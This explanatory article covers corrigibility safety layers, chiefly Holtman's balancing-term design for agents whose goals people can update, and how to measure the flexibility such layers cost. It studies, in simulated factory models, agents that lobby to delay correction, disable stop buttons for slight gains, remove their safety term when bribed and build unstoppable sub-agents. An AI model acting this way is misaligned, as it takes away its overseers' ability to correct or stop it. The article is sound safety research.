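# What safety layers cost an agent's flexibility, and how to restore it without weakening safety

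## What a safety layer is and what it can cost an agent

A safety layer is a mechanism that designers add to an artificial agent, separate from the agent's task goal, to guarantee a stated property of its behaviour. One layer might ensure that the agent never resists an operator who switches it off. Another might stop a robot arm from moving while a person stands within reach. The exact statement that a layer should make true is called its safety property, or guarantee. Layers can also have unwanted effects that the guarantee does not require. For example, an agent may stop maintaining equipment that it will need later, or refuse harmless work. Measuring such losses requires a few concepts from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards.

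### Agents, rewards and values

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) uses the example of an agent that runs a car factory. In each time step, it can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. A reward function scores the result, giving 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, so a step of petrol production earns 20 and a step of electric production earns 10.

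Agents of this kind usually weigh early rewards more heavily than late ones. A discount factor, written γ and set between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 20 that is ten steps away counts as about 7 today. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state in which the agent may find itself. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on:

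V(s) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here E stands for the average over all chance outcomes, and a value function gives this number for every state. A factory that built petrol cars forever would have a value of 20 + 18 + 16.2 and so on, which adds up to 200. The optimal policy is the one with the highest value, and much of the theory of safety layers assumes the agent has found it.

The discount factor strongly affects how such an agent treats its equipment. Suppose the petrol line will break for good after ten steps unless the agent pauses now to service it, which forfeits one step's reward of 20. At γ = 0.9, all production from that point on is worth about 70 today, so the agent pauses. At γ = 0.5, the same production is worth about 0.04, so the agent lets the line break. Because this neglect can occur without a safety layer, anyone who suspects a layer of causing neglected maintenance needs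 the same agent without the layer as a baseline.

### Where the idea comes from and where a layer can sit

Safety engineers have long used layers of protection. A chemical plant may have an alarm, an automatic shutdown and a relief valve between a fault and an explosion. *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, an entry in the process safety glossary of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), requires such a layer to be able to stop the accident whatever started it and whatever the other layers do. Most of the benefit comes from this independence. If two layers each fail once in every hundred times they are needed, and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in ten thousand. If both draw power from the same cable, a single cut can disable both, so they may fail together more often than that.

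*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) applies this design approach to agents with artificial general intelligence (AGI), hypothetical systems that would match people at general problem solving. Holtman describes safety layers as subsystems with independent failure modes, which designers combine to reduce the risk of bad outcomes.

Designers can build a safety layer into the reward function by adding a term that makes the highest-value policy also a safe one. Holtman's own layer, which lets people replace the agent's goal, works this way. The added term changes which action the agent computes as best, rather than blocking actions. The drawback is that the layer depends entirely on the agent's own planning, so a fault in the planning can also disable the protection.

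Designers can also place a layer, called a safety filter, between the agent's chosen action and the world without changing the task reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Emam, Notomista and colleagues, 2021) describes the common form of this filter, which projects each action onto a set of safe actions. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), such a layer corrects a simulated spaceship's movements to keep it from hitting the walls of a corridor.

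Developers also commonly place safety layers around language models, which generate text. A model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools such as a web browser or a command line. Software screens the incoming text, the replies and the tool calls, and some systems ask a person before running a risky command.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) criticizes adding protections to an agent after the fact, comparing it to fitting a refrigerating element in a toaster that burns the bread. If an agent has a reason to deceive its operators, the paper argues, penalizing deception will lead it to look for forms of deception that the penalty does not cover, and a sufficiently capable agent might find one. This is a serious objection to any layer that restrains an agent whose incentives conflict with the layer. It has less force against a layer that removes the bad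 incentive, which is the kind of design the paper goes on to study.

### Corrigibility

An agent is corrigible if it does not resist authorised people who correct, redirect or stop it. A reward maximiser is generally not corrigible, and Holtman's factory shows why. After six steps the people decide they no longer want petrol cars, and they press a button that changes the reward for a petrol car from 2 to −2. The agent can lobby to delay this decision, but it gives up one petrol car for each step of lobbying. If a step of lobbying delays the button by one step, the agent gives up a reward of 2 and gains 10, because it makes petrol cars instead of electric ones for one more step. Even if that gain lies six steps ahead and γ is 0.9, it is still worth more than 5, so the agent has a reason to lobby without disliking correction.

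The philosopher Stuart Armstrong proposed an early remedy in *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection, and asked how to keep the AI from seizing the detonator. He proposed correcting the AI's utility function, which scores whole outcomes, so that the AI expects the same utility whether or not the explosives go off. If it expects 100 from carrying on and 0 from destruction, the correction adds 100 to the outcomes in which it is destroyed. The AI then gains nothing by interfering with the detonator.

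Soares and colleagues, with Armstrong among them, introduced corrigibility as a research problem and asked for more than indifference. In their account a corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes or builds new systems. For the simple case of a shutdown button they wrote down five conditions on the agent's utility function:

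- It must make the agent shut down when someone presses the button.
- It must give the agent no incentive to prevent the press.
- It must give the agent no incentive to cause the press.
- It must lead the agent to build only successors and sub-agents that also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

They then tested a variation on Armstrong's correction against this list, and it failed, in part on the fourth condition. Suppose an agent writes the control software for heavy construction machinery. If making the machines halt on a shutdown command would set back its normal goal even slightly, the agent will leave that function out, however bad the consequences would be in a shutdown. The correction makes the agent plan as if nobody will ever press the button, and also compensates it for whatever goes wrong if somebody does. This removes the agent's reason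 to prepare for a shutdown along with its reason to resist one.

Researchers disagree about whether anyone has since met all five conditions. Holtman claims to have proved that his 2019 design does, but he also reports that an agent can provably meet all five and still be less corrigible than one would like. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) finds that existing proposals meet the conditions only in part, and criticizes indifference methods because they ensure neither honesty nor obedient successors.

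### Two meanings of "side effect"

In AI safety, a side effect is usually damage an agent does to its surroundings while pursuing its goal. The standard example is a mobile robot that breaks a vase while driving around. Holtman notes that designers can respond with a penalty that applies when a sensor detects a broken vase.

A safety layer's side effect is any loss of flexibility it causes that the safety property does not require, where flexibility means what the agent is able to do. Preventing the agent from doing damage can easily cause such a loss. Suppose the vase penalty is so large that the robot, unsure of its steering, refuses to enter any room with a vase. The vases survive, but the rooms stay dirty. By driving slowly, the robot could have cleaned the rooms without breaking the vases.

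### The price of safety and the recoverable loss

Some loss is unavoidable. An agent that earned part of its reward by unsafe means will earn less once it stops. Two reference points help to separate this loss from the rest. The unrestricted optimum is the highest value that any policy could reach if there were no safety property to respect. The best safe result is the highest value that a policy can reach while the property holds. Then:

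- price of safety = unrestricted optimum − best safe result
- side effect of the layer = best safe result − what the layered agent achieves

Suppose the factory agent could earn 100 if it were free to lobby, and 90 under the best plan without lobbying. After designers add a safety layer, the agent stops lobbying but also lets some machinery decay, and it earns 70. The price of safety is 10 (100 − 90) and the side effect is 20 (90 − 70). A before-and-after comparison would show a loss of 30, which overstates the price of safety because some policy fully satisfies the guarantee and earns 90. A compensation is a change that wins back some of the missing 20 while the safety property still holds. If the agent earned 95 after an attempted compensation, the guarantee must have failed, because no safe policy earns that much.

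In theory, a safety layer can leave an optimal agent with all the reward that safety allows. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a layer that replaces only unsafe actions, each with a randomly chosen safe one, and proves that the best policies under this layer are also the best among all safe policies. However, a learning agent may not find those policies. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) warns that a shield, which is a filter that withholds risky actions, may restrict exploration and leave the agent with a suboptimal policy. Agents can also learn suboptimal policies without a layer. If the baseline agent reaches only 95 of a possible 100, the whole gap between the layered agent and the best safe result should not be attributed to the layer.

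Whether a loss of performance counts as a price or a side effect also depends on how designers word the safety property. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, uses "safety tax" for any performance that designers sacrifice for safety, without dividing it further. His main example is a training method from Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who reward agents for being neutral about how long an episode lasts, so that they have no reason to resist being shut down. The agents collect coins on a small grid. In Thorstad's illustration, an episode lasts two steps, and pressing a button adds three more. An ordinary agent tends to press the button and collect both coins. A fully neutral agent chooses the short and long episodes equally often, so it collects fewer coins on average, and the shortfall grows without limit as the number of coins reachable in the longer episode increases.

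If the safety property is neutrality itself, the whole shortfall is unavoidable, because no neutral agent can do better. Thorstad considers a narrower requirement: the agent should shut down on request when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, and should not try to prevent such requests. Pressing a button to gather more coins on a harmless grid violates neither part. Under that requirement, the same shortfall is a side effect and in principle recoverable. There may still be a case for neutrality. Elliott Thornley, whose work the training method builds on, argues that it would be difficult to train agents directly to be averse to manipulating shutdown buttons. A guarantee that designers can actually instil may justify a larger shortfall.

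The same example shows how a choice of measure can hide a loss. Cullen and colleagues define "Usefulness" by comparing an agent with the best possible collector for an episode of the same length. The neutral agent gets the maximum score even though it collects fewer coins. Thorstad points out that Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this gap. The yardstick works only if the unrestricted optimum, the best safe result and the achieved result are all measured on the same scale.

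### Performance now and readiness for later goals

Flexibility covers both how well an agent serves its present goal and how ready it is for goals people may give it later. A safety layer can harm either one without harming the other. The neutral coin collector does worse at its present task, but it can still move anywhere on the grid and would be no less able to start a different task.

The factory in Holtman's 2020 paper shows the opposite case. The machinery for electric cars will break unless the agent interrupts production to maintain it. While its goal is to build petrol cars, the agent with the safety layer skips the maintenance and builds them without a pause, which is the best it can do for that goal. When people switch the goal to electric cars, the agent accepts the change, builds electric cars for three steps until the machinery fails, and then stands idle for the rest of the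 run. A test that stopped before the switch would have ranked this agent above the baseline agent, which gave up a step of production for the maintenance. To catch the loss, an evaluator also has to test the agent on the later goal, comparing how many electric cars it can still build with how many it could have built under the best safe policy.

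## Stating the guarantee of a layer that lets people change an agent's goals

We need to know the exact guarantee and the construction behind it to judge whether the factory agent could have accepted its new goal and still kept the electric line in working order.

### The terminal and the two reward functions

Holtman's 2020 design gives people an input terminal for sending the agent a new reward function while it runs, perhaps to close a loophole, set a different task or make the agent switch itself off. In the post that announced the design, *AGI agent safety by iteratively improving the utility*, Holtman warns that such a terminal is very dangerous without further protection. A smart enough agent could use it to enter a reward function with infinite values, and might attack anyone who tried to stop it. It could also manipulate people into abandoning an update that would lower its expected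 score.

The safety layer counters these incentives by splitting the reward into a replaceable part and a fixed part. The replaceable part, called the payload reward function, comes from the terminal and defines the agent's current task. The fixed part, called the container reward function, is in the agent's compute core, the computer that plans its actions. It uses the current payload reward function and adds a balancing term whenever that function changes.

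The container therefore has to detect a change. Holtman divides the state of the world into three components, written i, p and x:

- i is the payload that the terminal supplies now.
- p is the payload that it supplied one time step ago.
- x is everything else, including the machinery, the people and the physical parts of the terminal.

As long as nobody sends a new payload, i and p are equal. After an update they differ for one step. For a step from state ipx to state i′p′x′, the container reward is:

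R(ipx, i′p′x′) = i(x, x′), if i = p

R(ipx, i′p′x′) = i(x, x′) + V[p](ipx) − V[i](ipx), if i ≠ p

Here i(x, x′) is the current payload's score for the step, for example 20 for ten petrol cars. V[p](ipx) is the highest value the agent could reach from its present state if it pursued the old payload forever and ignored the terminal. V[i](ipx) is the same quantity for the new payload. The balancing term, V[p] − V[i], compensates the agent for any value it loses by the change and removes any it gains.

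Suppose keeping the old payload is worth 200 and switching to the new one is worth 100. The balancing term is then 100, so the agent's total expectation stays at 200. If somebody sends a payload worth a million, the term is 200 minus a million, and the total is again 200. The agent therefore gains nothing by keeping an old payload or by sending itself a new one with a higher value. The term is only a number in the agent's planning calculation, so nobody has to provide anything of that value.

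The term derives from Armstrong's correction for the AI with the detonator. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) adapts that correction to an agent that maximises one utility function up to a transition and another after it. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* gives the general rule, which is to compensate the agent by the difference between the two expected values. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* that designers can apply such corrections even to a reward function too complex for them to understand fully.

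Armstrong wrote the two values in the difference as expectations, one conditional on the change happening and the other on it not happening. According to the announcement post, an agent may be unable to evaluate these. If it is certain that an update is coming, for instance, "no update" has probability zero, and conditioning on it means dividing by zero. V[p] avoids this problem because it does not depend on how likely the old payload is to survive. The agent starts from its present state and works out a hypothetical future in which it pursues the old payload regardless of the terminal.

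### The factory with and without the balancing term

Holtman tests the layer on the car factory, where the update replaces a payload called R_P with one called R_E. With the weights of the 2019 version, they are:

R_P = 2 × new petrol cars + 1 × new electric cars

R_E = −2 × new petrol cars + 1 × new electric cars

The agent makes nine petrol cars instead of ten in a step when it lobbies. Without lobbying, the update arrives after the sixth step. The lobbying power L is the number of steps by which one step of lobbying delays the update. L represents several things, including the agent's intelligence, the loopholes in any rule against lobbying, and the ability of people and their institutions to resist.

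Holtman simulated the 2019 factory over 25 steps at many levels of L. The simulated agent predicts its world perfectly, so it knows when the update will come. Writing p for a step of petrol production, > for lobbying, # for the update and e for electric production, the baseline agent with L = 0.2 begins like this:

ppppp>p#eee…

The single step of lobbying gives the agent a seventh step before the update. At L = 0.5, the agent lobbies in every step before the update except the last. At L = 1, each step of lobbying delays the update by a full step, and the agent holds it off until the end of the run. At L = 5, the agent needs to lobby in only one step out of five after the first few to keep the update from ever arriving. A strong lobbyist can thus lobby less than a weak one and still do more to defeat the people's decision, so counting how often an agent lobbies would be a poor measure of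 how corrigible it is.

With the balancing term, the agent behaves the same way at every level of L that Holtman reports for it (0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5):

pppppp#eee…

The agent builds petrol cars for six steps, accepts the update and switches to electric cars at once. This result is specific to this model. In a second factory model, where people can also respond by attacking the factory, Holtman found that some lobbying returned.

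Designers could get the same behaviour by choosing the rewards in advance, but only if they chose exactly the right value. With L at 0.6, Holtman varied the reward for an electric car after the change. At exactly 2, the lobbying disappeared, because an electric car was then worth as much as a petrol car had been before. At 1.5 the agent lobbied to delay the change, and at 2.5 it lobbied to bring it forward. Designers would also have to set the value before switching the agent on, because if people chose it at the moment of the change, the agent could lobby them over that choice too. With the balancing term, nobody has to choose the value, because the agent computes the right correction when the new payload arrives.

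### The two properties

A simulation of one factory cannot show what the layer does elsewhere. Holtman therefore proves two properties that hold for any payload and any world that meets certain conditions.

Under property S1, the layered agent always takes the same action as an agent with the same current payload whose payload will never change. In symbols:

π(ipx) = π[i](ipx)

Here π is the policy of the layered agent, and π[i] is the best policy for pursuing payload i forever. Before the update, the layered factory agent acts like a lifelong builder of petrol cars. Such a builder has no reason to lobby, since nothing at the terminal can affect its goal. After the update, the agent acts like a lifelong builder of electric cars, so it does not stall either.

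Other researchers have proposed similar requirements. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a switch between reward functions a seamless transition if the agent acts beforehand as if it did not expect the switch. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) defines a goal as corrigible if guaranteeing that it survives every update sent through the proper channels would never change which actions are best. The factory's baseline agent fails this test because it would stop lobbying if its goal were sure to survive.

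Under property S2, the agent is indifferent to who or what determines the future signals from the terminal. Holtman defines this exactly by comparing two worlds that differ only in the process behind the terminal. For example, a committee might send R_E after six steps in one world, while in the other somebody tosses a coin every morning to decide what to send. S2 holds if, in every state, the agent would take the same action in both worlds. Nayebi also uses the labels S1 and S2, but for two of the shutdown conditions of Soares and colleagues.

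An agent that satisfies S2 does not care who controls the terminal, so it has no reason to keep an intruder away from it. Armstrong says nobody would want an agent to accept illegitimate changes to its values, and he limits his agent's indifference to the kinds of update it is programmed to accept. In Holtman's design, anything that comes through the terminal counts as an update, so the owners have to secure the terminal by other means.

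Both properties require p to be a correct record of the previous payload (condition C1). If the terminal reported a false p, the balancing term would compensate the agent for losing a goal it never had.

S2 also requires a condition called C2, which says that changing i or p may affect the rest of the world, x, only through what the agent then does. A factory sensor that read i directly from the compute core would break C2, because a change in i would then show up in x. A sensor on the terminal's wiring would not, even if its readings always matched i, because Holtman treats i and p as digital copies inside the core and the physical terminal as part of x. S2 therefore does not protect the hardware, and designers have to guard separately against an agent that might take the terminal apart for spare parts.

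### Why the balancing term cancels the change

The reason S1 holds is easiest to see one step before an update. Suppose the factory runs forever, γ is 0.9, and people will send R_E at the end of the current step. If the agent lobbies now, with L = 1, the update comes one step later. Petrol production forever is worth 200 under R_P, as calculated earlier. Under R_E, the best plan is to build ten electric cars every step, which is worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 + ... = 100.

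| Agent | Build ten petrol cars now | Build nine and lobby now |
|---|---|---|
| Without the balancing term | 20 + 0.9 × 100 = 110 | 18 + 0.9 × 110 = 117 |
| With the balancing term | 20 + 0.9 × 200 = 200 | 18 + 0.9 × 200 = 198 |

Without the term, lobbying is better by 7. With the term, the update adds 200 − 100 = 100 to the 100 that the agent will earn from electric cars, so its future is worth 200 whether the update comes now or later. The two actions then differ only in the lost petrol car, which makes lobbying worse by 2.

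The argument does not depend on these numbers. In any state, the layered agent's total expectation equals V[p], the value of pursuing the previous payload forever. By C1, the current payload, i, becomes the previous payload at the next step. The next state is therefore worth exactly as much as pursuing i forever, whatever arrives at the terminal. To compare actions, the agent adds each action's immediate reward under i to the discounted value of pursuing i forever. An agent whose payload could never change would make the same comparison and so pick the same action.

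In the step where the update takes effect, the balancing term depends only on the agent's current state. It therefore adds the same amount to the value of every available action and leaves their ranking unchanged, so the agent picks the best action for its new payload. To cover any number of later updates, Holtman's proof starts from an agent with no steps left, for which every value is zero, and works backwards one step at a time. Discounting then extends the result to infinite runs if the rewards are bounded.

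S2 follows from S1. An agent with a permanent payload makes its plans without regard to the terminal. As long as C2 keeps the signals from affecting the rest of the world directly, replacing the person at the terminal does not change those plans.

### The stop-button version and the limits of the proof

The 2019 predecessor of this design handles a single event, in which people press a button and the agent changes from its normal reward function, N, to another one, S, that the designers have fixed in advance. In the step after the press, the agent's reward includes a correction function:

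f_c(rx) = V(N, Nx) − V(S, Sx)

In this notation, r is the agent's current reward function and x is the rest of the world. V(N, Nx) is the value, scored by N, that the agent could expect if it still held N, and V(S, Sx) is the same for S. With N as the old payload and S as the new one, f_c plays the same role as the balancing term. The 2020 version generalises it to any sequence of payloads, including ones nobody had thought of when the agent was first switched on.

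The earlier work also shows that small incentives can sway an indifferent agent. Holtman gave it two further actions, one that pressed the button and one that disabled it for good. The agent avoided both when they reduced that step's car production by 1 per cent, but would take either when they raised it by 1 per cent. This is consistent with S1, since an agent that expects to build petrol cars forever would also take the extra production and ignore what happened to the button. But most people would not call an agent safe if it disables its own stop button to make an extra tenth of a car. The layer removes only the incentives that come from the change of goal, so designers have to make sure that tampering with the button always carries a penalty for the agent.

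The guarantee can also fail if the agent gains enough by removing the layer. In the 2019 model, the reward function is part of the world, so events can alter it. Holtman imagines a cat that offers the agent extra petrol cars if it removes f_c from its reward function. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, then lobbied like the baseline agent. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function, it refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006. A larger penalty would make the agent refuse larger offers, but it could also make the agent devote a lot of resources to protection against unlikely hazards such as giant meteorites. Holtman concludes that no agent can be corrigible in every possible universe.

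The 2020 proofs avoid this problem by placing the container reward function and the rest of the compute core outside the part of the world that can change. Hudson objects that Holtman's approach requires a model of the world that leaves out the agent or the signals that correct it. The 2020 model includes the signals, as i and p, but the objection holds for the core. Holtman acknowledges that a real core can lose power or be damaged, and suggests physical measures such as backup power and a monitored safety zone around the core. S1 therefore covers only an agent whose core still works as designed.

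### A learning agent that starts out with S2

The agents so far know exactly how their world works, but a real agent would have to learn this. Many guarantees are impossible at first for an agent that is still learning. A robot that has just been switched on may not know what breaks a vase, so nobody can guarantee that it will never break one. But S2 concerns the agent's own decision process, so a learning agent can satisfy it as soon as it is switched on, and Holtman describes one that does.

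This agent learns two predictors from experience. One estimates the next signal from the terminal. The other estimates how the rest of the world will respond to an action, and it never receives i or p as input. The agent's internal model also sets the next p equal to the current i. C1 and C2 therefore hold inside the model, however bad its predictions are. The agent plans a limited number of steps ahead within this model, using the balancing term, and the proof of S2 applies to its plans even if both predictors start with random guesses.

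S1 carries over in a weaker form. The learner acts like another learner that has the same knowledge and planning horizon but a payload that never changes. Either may choose badly, because neither knows the world well enough to find the best action.

The design works only for agents that plan with an explicit model. The announcement post contrasts it with Q-learning, a common method in which an agent learns directly from past rewards which actions tend to lead to more reward. A Q-learning agent given the container reward could develop a drive to reverse updates, because doing so would return it to familiar situations. Holtman's agent instead works out what an agent with a permanent payload would do in the world it has learned about, including everything it has learned about the terminal.

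Holtman states, without proof, that designers could replace the predictor for the terminal with a rule that the signal never changes, and the agent would behave the same. Even an agent that has learned to predict an update perfectly plans as if the update will never come, a trait Holtman calls bureaucratic blindness. This is why the agent does not lobby, and also why the factory agent let its electric line break. Servicing the line reduces petrol car output, and an agent that plans to build petrol cars forever gains nothing from a working electric line. As long as the payload rewards only car production under R_P, S1 requires the agent to skip the maintenance. But S1 doesn't limit what people put in the payload, so they can try to recover the lost ability there without changing the layer.

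## Finding out which abilities the layer makes the agent neglect

People can use the payload to protect an ability only if they know it is at risk. S1 narrows the search to abilities that would be useful only after the payload changes. The layered agent acts like an agent whose payload never changes, so it has no reason to build or keep them. An evaluator can find these abilities by comparing the layered agent with the baseline agent, which has the same payload but no balancing term.

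### Running two agents in the same world

To compare the two agents, the evaluator first lists goal changes that people might make. For the factory, these could include switching to electric cars, switching to some other product and shutting down completely. For each change, the evaluator works out what equipment and supplies the new goal would need, then gives both simulated agents the option to build, maintain or discard one of them. The agents run in the same world, and the evaluator compares what they do before the goal changes and what they can still do afterward.

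In the 2019 work, Holtman often made a new option available at only one time step, which kept the results easy to read. His simulator also reports every action that ties for best. Picking one at random could hide an agent's indifference to something people care about a great deal. The simulated agents predict their world perfectly, so if one neglects its equipment, ignorance can't be the reason. An evaluator testing a learning agent would have to rule out ignorance separately.

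Varying the probability of an update is a useful first check. Armstrong proved that an agent with his original correction makes the same decisions before an event however probable it is. If an evaluator raises the probability of an update from 1 to 99 per cent and only the baseline agent changes its preparations, the layer is probably causing neglect.

### Equipment that the agent never uses

Holtman ran such a comparison in 2020 by letting the factory agent invest in its petrol line. The agent can stop production for one step to install extra equipment that lets it build 16 petrol cars per step instead of 10. It gives up a reward of 20 for the ten cars it doesn't build during that step, then earns 12 more in each later step of petrol production. Without lobbying, the update to electric cars arrives after step 6.

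Whether the investment is worthwhile depends on how many petrol steps remain. At γ = 0.9, an agent that invests at step 3 gains 12 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about 29.3, for a net gain of about 9.3. The table compares this result with that of an agent that expects to build petrol cars forever. All values are discounted to the step in which the agent invests.

| Investment at step | Petrol steps left | Net value if the update comes after step 6 | Net value if petrol production never ends |
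|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | +9.3 | +88 |
| 4 | 2 | +0.5 | +88 |
| 5 | 1 | −9.2 | +88 |
| 6 | 0 | −20 | +88 |

The layered agent chooses according to the last column, so it invests at any of these steps if it gets the chance. If the chance comes at step 6, it stops production, installs the equipment, accepts the update and never uses the equipment.

The agent doesn't count this as a loss because of the balancing term. When the update arrives, the term compensates the agent for the petrol production it might have had, including production with the new equipment. Petrol production forever is worth 200 without the equipment and 320 with it, so the investment adds 120 to the compensation. Discounted by one step, this is 108, so the agent calculates a profit of 88 after the cost of 20, even though nobody will build the extra cars.

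The baseline agent invests only if it can at least break even before the update. With a lobbying power of 0.2, it invests at steps 3, 4 and 5 but not at step 6. It can break even at step 5 because lobbying gives it more time to produce petrol. With a lobbying power of 0.5, it delays the update long enough to invest at every step tested, from 3 to 8.

This makes the strong lobbyist a misleading comparison. Both it and the layered agent invest at step 6, so a record of investments alone would show no difference, although only the lobbyist later uses the equipment. A baseline agent with zero lobbying power avoids this problem. By the arithmetic in the table, it would invest only at steps 3 and 4, so the layer's side effect is the wasted investment at steps 5 and 6.

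The layered agent can also pass up investments that it should make. In a 2019 test, Holtman let it pause petrol production at step 3 to improve the electric line, which normally builds 10 cars per step. It refused when the improvement would raise output to 15 or 20 cars, and accepted at 25. At a reward of 1 each, 25 electric cars earn more than the 20 that a step of petrol production earns, so the agent started building electric cars at once. It accepted for that reason, and not because it foresaw the update. An agent that planned for the update would also have accepted an increase to 20 cars, because in a run without end it would add about 66 in reward, valued as of step 3, and the agent would forgo 20 to get it.

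### Maintenance and over-specialisation

Neglected maintenance does more damage, because the agent can permanently lose an ability. In the 2020 maintenance test, the agent has to stop production for maintenance at step 3 to keep the electric line from breaking at step 10. The baseline agent stops, but the layered agent skips the maintenance and ends up idle. It could still build petrol cars, but ten of them would score −20 under the new payload, so its best remaining option is to stay idle.

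If the run never ended, electric production from step 10 onwards would be worth about 48 as of step 3. An agent that planned for the update would therefore gain about 28 from the maintenance, after subtracting 20 for lost production. The layered agent counts the lost production but ignores the value of the later electric production.

Reducing the sacrifice that maintenance requires doesn't solve the problem. In the 2019 version of the test, the agent has to give up only a single petrol car to protect the electric line, and the layered agent still won't do it. Under S1, it would refuse even the smallest sacrifice unless its payload gave it another reason to keep the line. An evaluator can therefore reduce the sacrifice step by step to tell neglect caused by the layer from a judgement that maintenance isn't worthwhile. The baseline agent will at some point start to service the line, while the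 layered agent will keep refusing until maintenance requires no sacrifice.

The agent might also destroy equipment deliberately. Holtman lists as a known concern that an agent may over-specialise and take apart every actuator (a device it uses to act on the world) that its current payload does not need. Suppose that at step 3 the agent could scrap the electric line and use the parts to build one extra petrol car. The layered agent would gain 2 and count no loss. In an endless run, an agent that expected the update would lose about 66. An evaluator who checks only whether the agent maintains its equipment would miss this, so the test should also give the agent chances to sell, scrap or convert equipment.

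### Sub-agents that cannot be stopped

An agent can also leave behind something that works against the next goal. Holtman tested this by letting the factory agent build a second petrol line with its own controller, or sub-agent. There were two types of sub-agent, which cost the same. One stops when the main agent signals it, while the other can't process the signal and builds petrol cars whatever happens.

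The baseline agent builds the stoppable type because it foresees that petrol cars will count against it after the update. The layered agent is indifferent, and the simulator lists both types as equally good. But the choice matters a lot to people because, after the update, an unstoppable line produces ten unwanted cars per step, for a score of −20, while the main line earns 10 from electric cars. The factory then scores −10 in every step, although its main agent does exactly what people asked.

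Even when the layered agent can stop the second line, it does so late. The stop signal takes one step to work, so the baseline agent sends it just before the update. The layered agent waits until after the update, so the second line builds ten more unwanted petrol cars before it stops.

The agent is indifferent between the two types, so it would choose whichever is cheaper and leave out the stop function if it cost extra. Holtman suggests that society could make components with built-in stop functions cheaper than those without. He also expects advanced agents in an uncertain world to want control over their sub-agents anyway, because they can't be sure which sub-goals they will pursue later. This seems plausible for a sub-agent with a temporary job, but less so for a petrol line that an agent expects to run forever.

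Comparison with the baseline agent misses abilities that the baseline agent also neglects. Suppose the sub-agent builds only petrol engines, not whole cars. The new payload penalises finished petrol cars but ignores engines, so even the baseline agent has no reason to make engine production stoppable. Both agents would behave the same, and the evaluator would find no side effect. The fault lies in what the payload measures, and people can find it only by asking what they would want stopped.

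### Bureaucratic blindness

These failures share a cause, which Holtman calls bureaucratic blindness. The agent can predict that its payload will be updated, but it plans as if the payload would stay the same.

Holtman compares it to a government agency that grants subsidies for solar panels. Even if the civil servants know that the policy will soon change and that there is convincing evidence against the current grants, they keep processing applications under the old rules until the change takes effect. He considers this a property the agency has by construction, not a flaw in its decision making.

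Project teams in large companies often work in a similar way. A team may list cancellation of the project as a risk, then declare that risk out of scope. It plans as if its budget, schedule and goals will stay the same, so it does not lobby senior managers to keep the project alive, and those managers stay in control.

A civil servant who ignores next year's policy usually can't sell the office building, and other people maintain the equipment that the next policy will need. The factory agent, however, controls everything, including the machinery for goals it does not yet have. The side effects of ignoring future goals are therefore likely to grow with the share of resources the agent manages, so an evaluator could start with the resources that nobody else maintains.

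### Betting against an update

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a related behaviour called effective disbelief, in which an agent acts as if some event could never happen. In their example, an agent that is certain a coin will land tails will bet against heads at any odds. If a bet on a fair coin gains 1 on tails and loses 1,000 on heads, an ordinary agent would refuse it, because the average loss is 499.5. The disbelieving agent would accept it, because it treats the gain of 1 as certain.

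Designers can produce this behaviour without giving the agent a false belief. They make its reward a constant, c, whenever the event Z happens, and leave the reward R unchanged otherwise:

R′ = c if Z happens, and R if it does not

In the coin bet, the agent receives c after heads whether or not it took the bet. Only the outcome for tails can affect its choice, so it accepts. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the two kinds of agent behave identically, as long as the agent can't influence the probability of Z.

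In one example of effective disbelief, a robot at a concert hands out wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink, and later serves drinks to anyone who wears one. A human checks 1 per cent of the guests. The robot gives everybody a wristband, because that lets it serve more drinks. If its reward is instead set to zero whenever no human checks, it acts as if a human will always check, and gives wristbands only to guests it believes are old enough. But its reward no longer depends on what happens to the other 99 per cent of guests, so it would accept any harm to them in return for a slightly better result in the checked cases.

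Holtman's balancing term is closer to another method in the same paper, a corrective reward for a smooth change from one goal to the next. But thinking in terms of bets is still a good way to predict what the layered agent will neglect. An evaluator can look for any deal that brings a small gain under the current payload and a large loss after the payload changes. Holtman has not simulated the following cases, but S1 implies the same choice in each.

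An engine supplier offers the agent enough free parts to build one extra petrol car if it signs a contract with a ruinous cancellation fee. The agent signs because it never expects to cancel. A buyer offers the same parts for the factory's whole stock of batteries, and the agent sells. The cable to the input terminal corrodes, and the agent leaves it alone if repairing it would mean building even one fewer car.

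### What the agent still foresees

Holtman (2019) explains that the agent's calculations contain an exact prediction of when people will press the button, and that in some corner cases this prediction affects what the agent does. He therefore warns that it is not completely accurate to say the agent believes the button will never be pressed. Even the more careful wording, that the agent decides on the counterfactual assumption of no press, does not cover every case, he adds.

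The 2020 factory model in which people can attack the factory shows the difference. To work out the balancing term, the agent imagines a future in which it keeps building petrol cars whatever arrives at the terminal. The people in that future still send the update. When they see petrol production continue, they conclude that something is broken, and after three steps they disable the petrol machinery. The agent therefore expects an update to lead to a loss of petrol cars. In the simulation, it lobbied to delay the update at lobbying powers from 0.4 to 0.8, but not at 0.3 or below, or at 1 or above.

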